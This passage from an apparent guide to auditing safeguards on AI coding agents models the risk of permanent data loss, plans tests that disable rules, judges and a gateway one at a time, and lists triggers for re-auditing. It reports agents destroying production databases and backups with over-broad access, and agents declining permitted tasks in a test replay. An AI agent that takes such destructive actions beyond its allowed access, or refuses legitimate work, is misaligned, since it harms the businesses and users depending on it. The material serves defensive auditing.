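Suppose that 1 attempt in 20 to restore a backup fails. The share of destructive commands that cause permanent loss is then

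$$0.0164 \times 0.05 \approx 0.0008.$$

This holds only if the backups survive the command that destroys the database. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted both at PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, and the company suffered a 30-hour outage (OECD, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026). The backups were on the same storage volume as the data, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*. The most recent copy that survived was months old. The agent had used an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but allowed much more.

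The invented company keeps its backups on separate storage, but the agent's token sometimes gives access to that too. Suppose that 1 in 4 destructive commands would also wipe the backups. The chance that recovery fails is then

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.05 = 0.2875,$$

and the share of commands that cause permanent loss is about 0.0047, nearly six times the earlier figure.

The company can compare backups with the other repairs by putting a dollar figure on the harm. If an outage with a successful recovery costs $50,000 and permanent loss costs $2 million, each destructive command the agent attempts costs the company about $10,000 on average. A gateway that fails closed would cut this to about $4,000. Putting the backups beyond the agent's reach would cut it to about $2,400, although the database would be destroyed just as often. Doing both would cut it to about $960.

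For this pathway alone, the backup repair is therefore the better choice. But it doesn't protect against stolen secrets, and the gateway repair also strengthens the checks on the second and third pathways, so the company should probably do both.

An engineer named Grigorev made similar repairs after a Claude Code agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, a website with a course management platform. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that his cloud provider restored the data within 24 hours. He then added backups in more places, daily restore tests and deletion protection. An auditor would put the deletion protection in a separate column, because it can prevent the loss as well as limit it.

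### Testing the matrix in a copy

The company tests its model of the safeguards by disabling them one at a time, much as *Which Defense Closes Which Threat* (2026) compares versions of a chat service with different defences. The company runs the test in a copy of the system with made-up bookings, no working passwords and no internet connection. Before the test begins, someone who did not build the copy checks every route out of it. Each test command deletes one marked record, so a failure does no damage even in the copy.

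The auditor writes down the expected results first. For 1,000 test commands that resemble the destructive ones, they are:

| Disabled | Expected to get through |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 or 7 |
| Command rules | 50 |
| Judge A | 13 |
| Judge B | 13 |
| Both judges | 130 |
| Reviewer | 6 or 7 |
| Gateway | 1,000 |

The gateway stays up in every test except the last, so the first row corresponds to 0.0065. For the comparison with the reviewer's row, commands that judge A flags stay blocked when there is no reviewer. If that row matches the first, it confirms that the reviewer adds nothing to the automatic checks.

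Comparing the first two rows tests whether the rules are independent of the judges. If 50 commands get through without the rules and 20 still get through with them, the rules miss 40% of the commands that both judges miss. That is three times their usual rate, and it raises the overall figure from 0.0164 to about 0.030. A thousand commands are enough to detect a difference that large, but not to distinguish 10 misses from the expected 7.

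The company should send the test commands directly to the safeguards instead of waiting for the agent to misbehave. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) replayed five past mistakes by coding agents in isolated copies of a project, with and without the fix for each. One mistake was a command that had wiped unsaved work. The agent never tried that command in the replay, so the guard meant to block it was not tested, and an auditor should not count the absence of data loss as a success for the guard.

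A copy can also differ from the real system in ways that are easy to overlook. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's copies contained old deadlines, but the agents read the current date from the computer's clock, so the deadlines looked urgent. In 7 of the 30 main runs, the agent declined the task to protect the deadlines. Setting the clock back would have avoided this. All 30 runs cost about $3.55 in total, so a company can afford to repeat such tests often.

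### When to audit again

The company decides in advance which changes will make part of the audit out of date.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model behind the agent | All miss rates, using commands from the new model |
| New model or instructions for a judge | That judge's miss rate and the joint miss rate |
| New kind of work, or wider permissions | The lists of boundaries and pathways, and the test of the rules |
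| Change to the gateway or its exemptions | The outage test and the cut sets |
| Change to backups or access tokens | A full restore, and a check of what the agent can delete |
| Heavier workload for the reviewer | The test with planted commands |
| Incident or near miss, here or elsewhere | A check that the matrix has a row for it |

A change in the agent's work can matter as much as a new model. The company's agent might move into an area that its rules were not written for. If the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous commands there, as Yang's rule layer did, the share getting through would rise from 0.0164 to about 0.036, even if the judges did no worse.

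A supplier can replace the model behind a judge without anyone at the company making a decision, while the model name in the company's settings stays the same. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, all 1,638 requests for "deepseek-chat" went to a version with a different name. The company should therefore raise an alert whenever the model name returned with a verdict changes.

Exemptions can also accumulate. Anthropic found in June 2026 that about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that let some commands run without approval, and the share was rising by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Claude Code's automatic mode ignores the broadest of these rules. If exemptions at the invented company let 2% of destructive commands skip the gateway, they would more than double the share of those commands that gets through. The auditor should set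 a limit on exemptions and count them every month.

Scheduled retests can catch problems caused by changes that the list leaves out. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends that every rule for an agent record the model version that made it necessary and a date for testing it again. The company can record both for each cell of the matrix. Once the date passes, a "shown" cell goes back to "assumed" until someone repeats the test.
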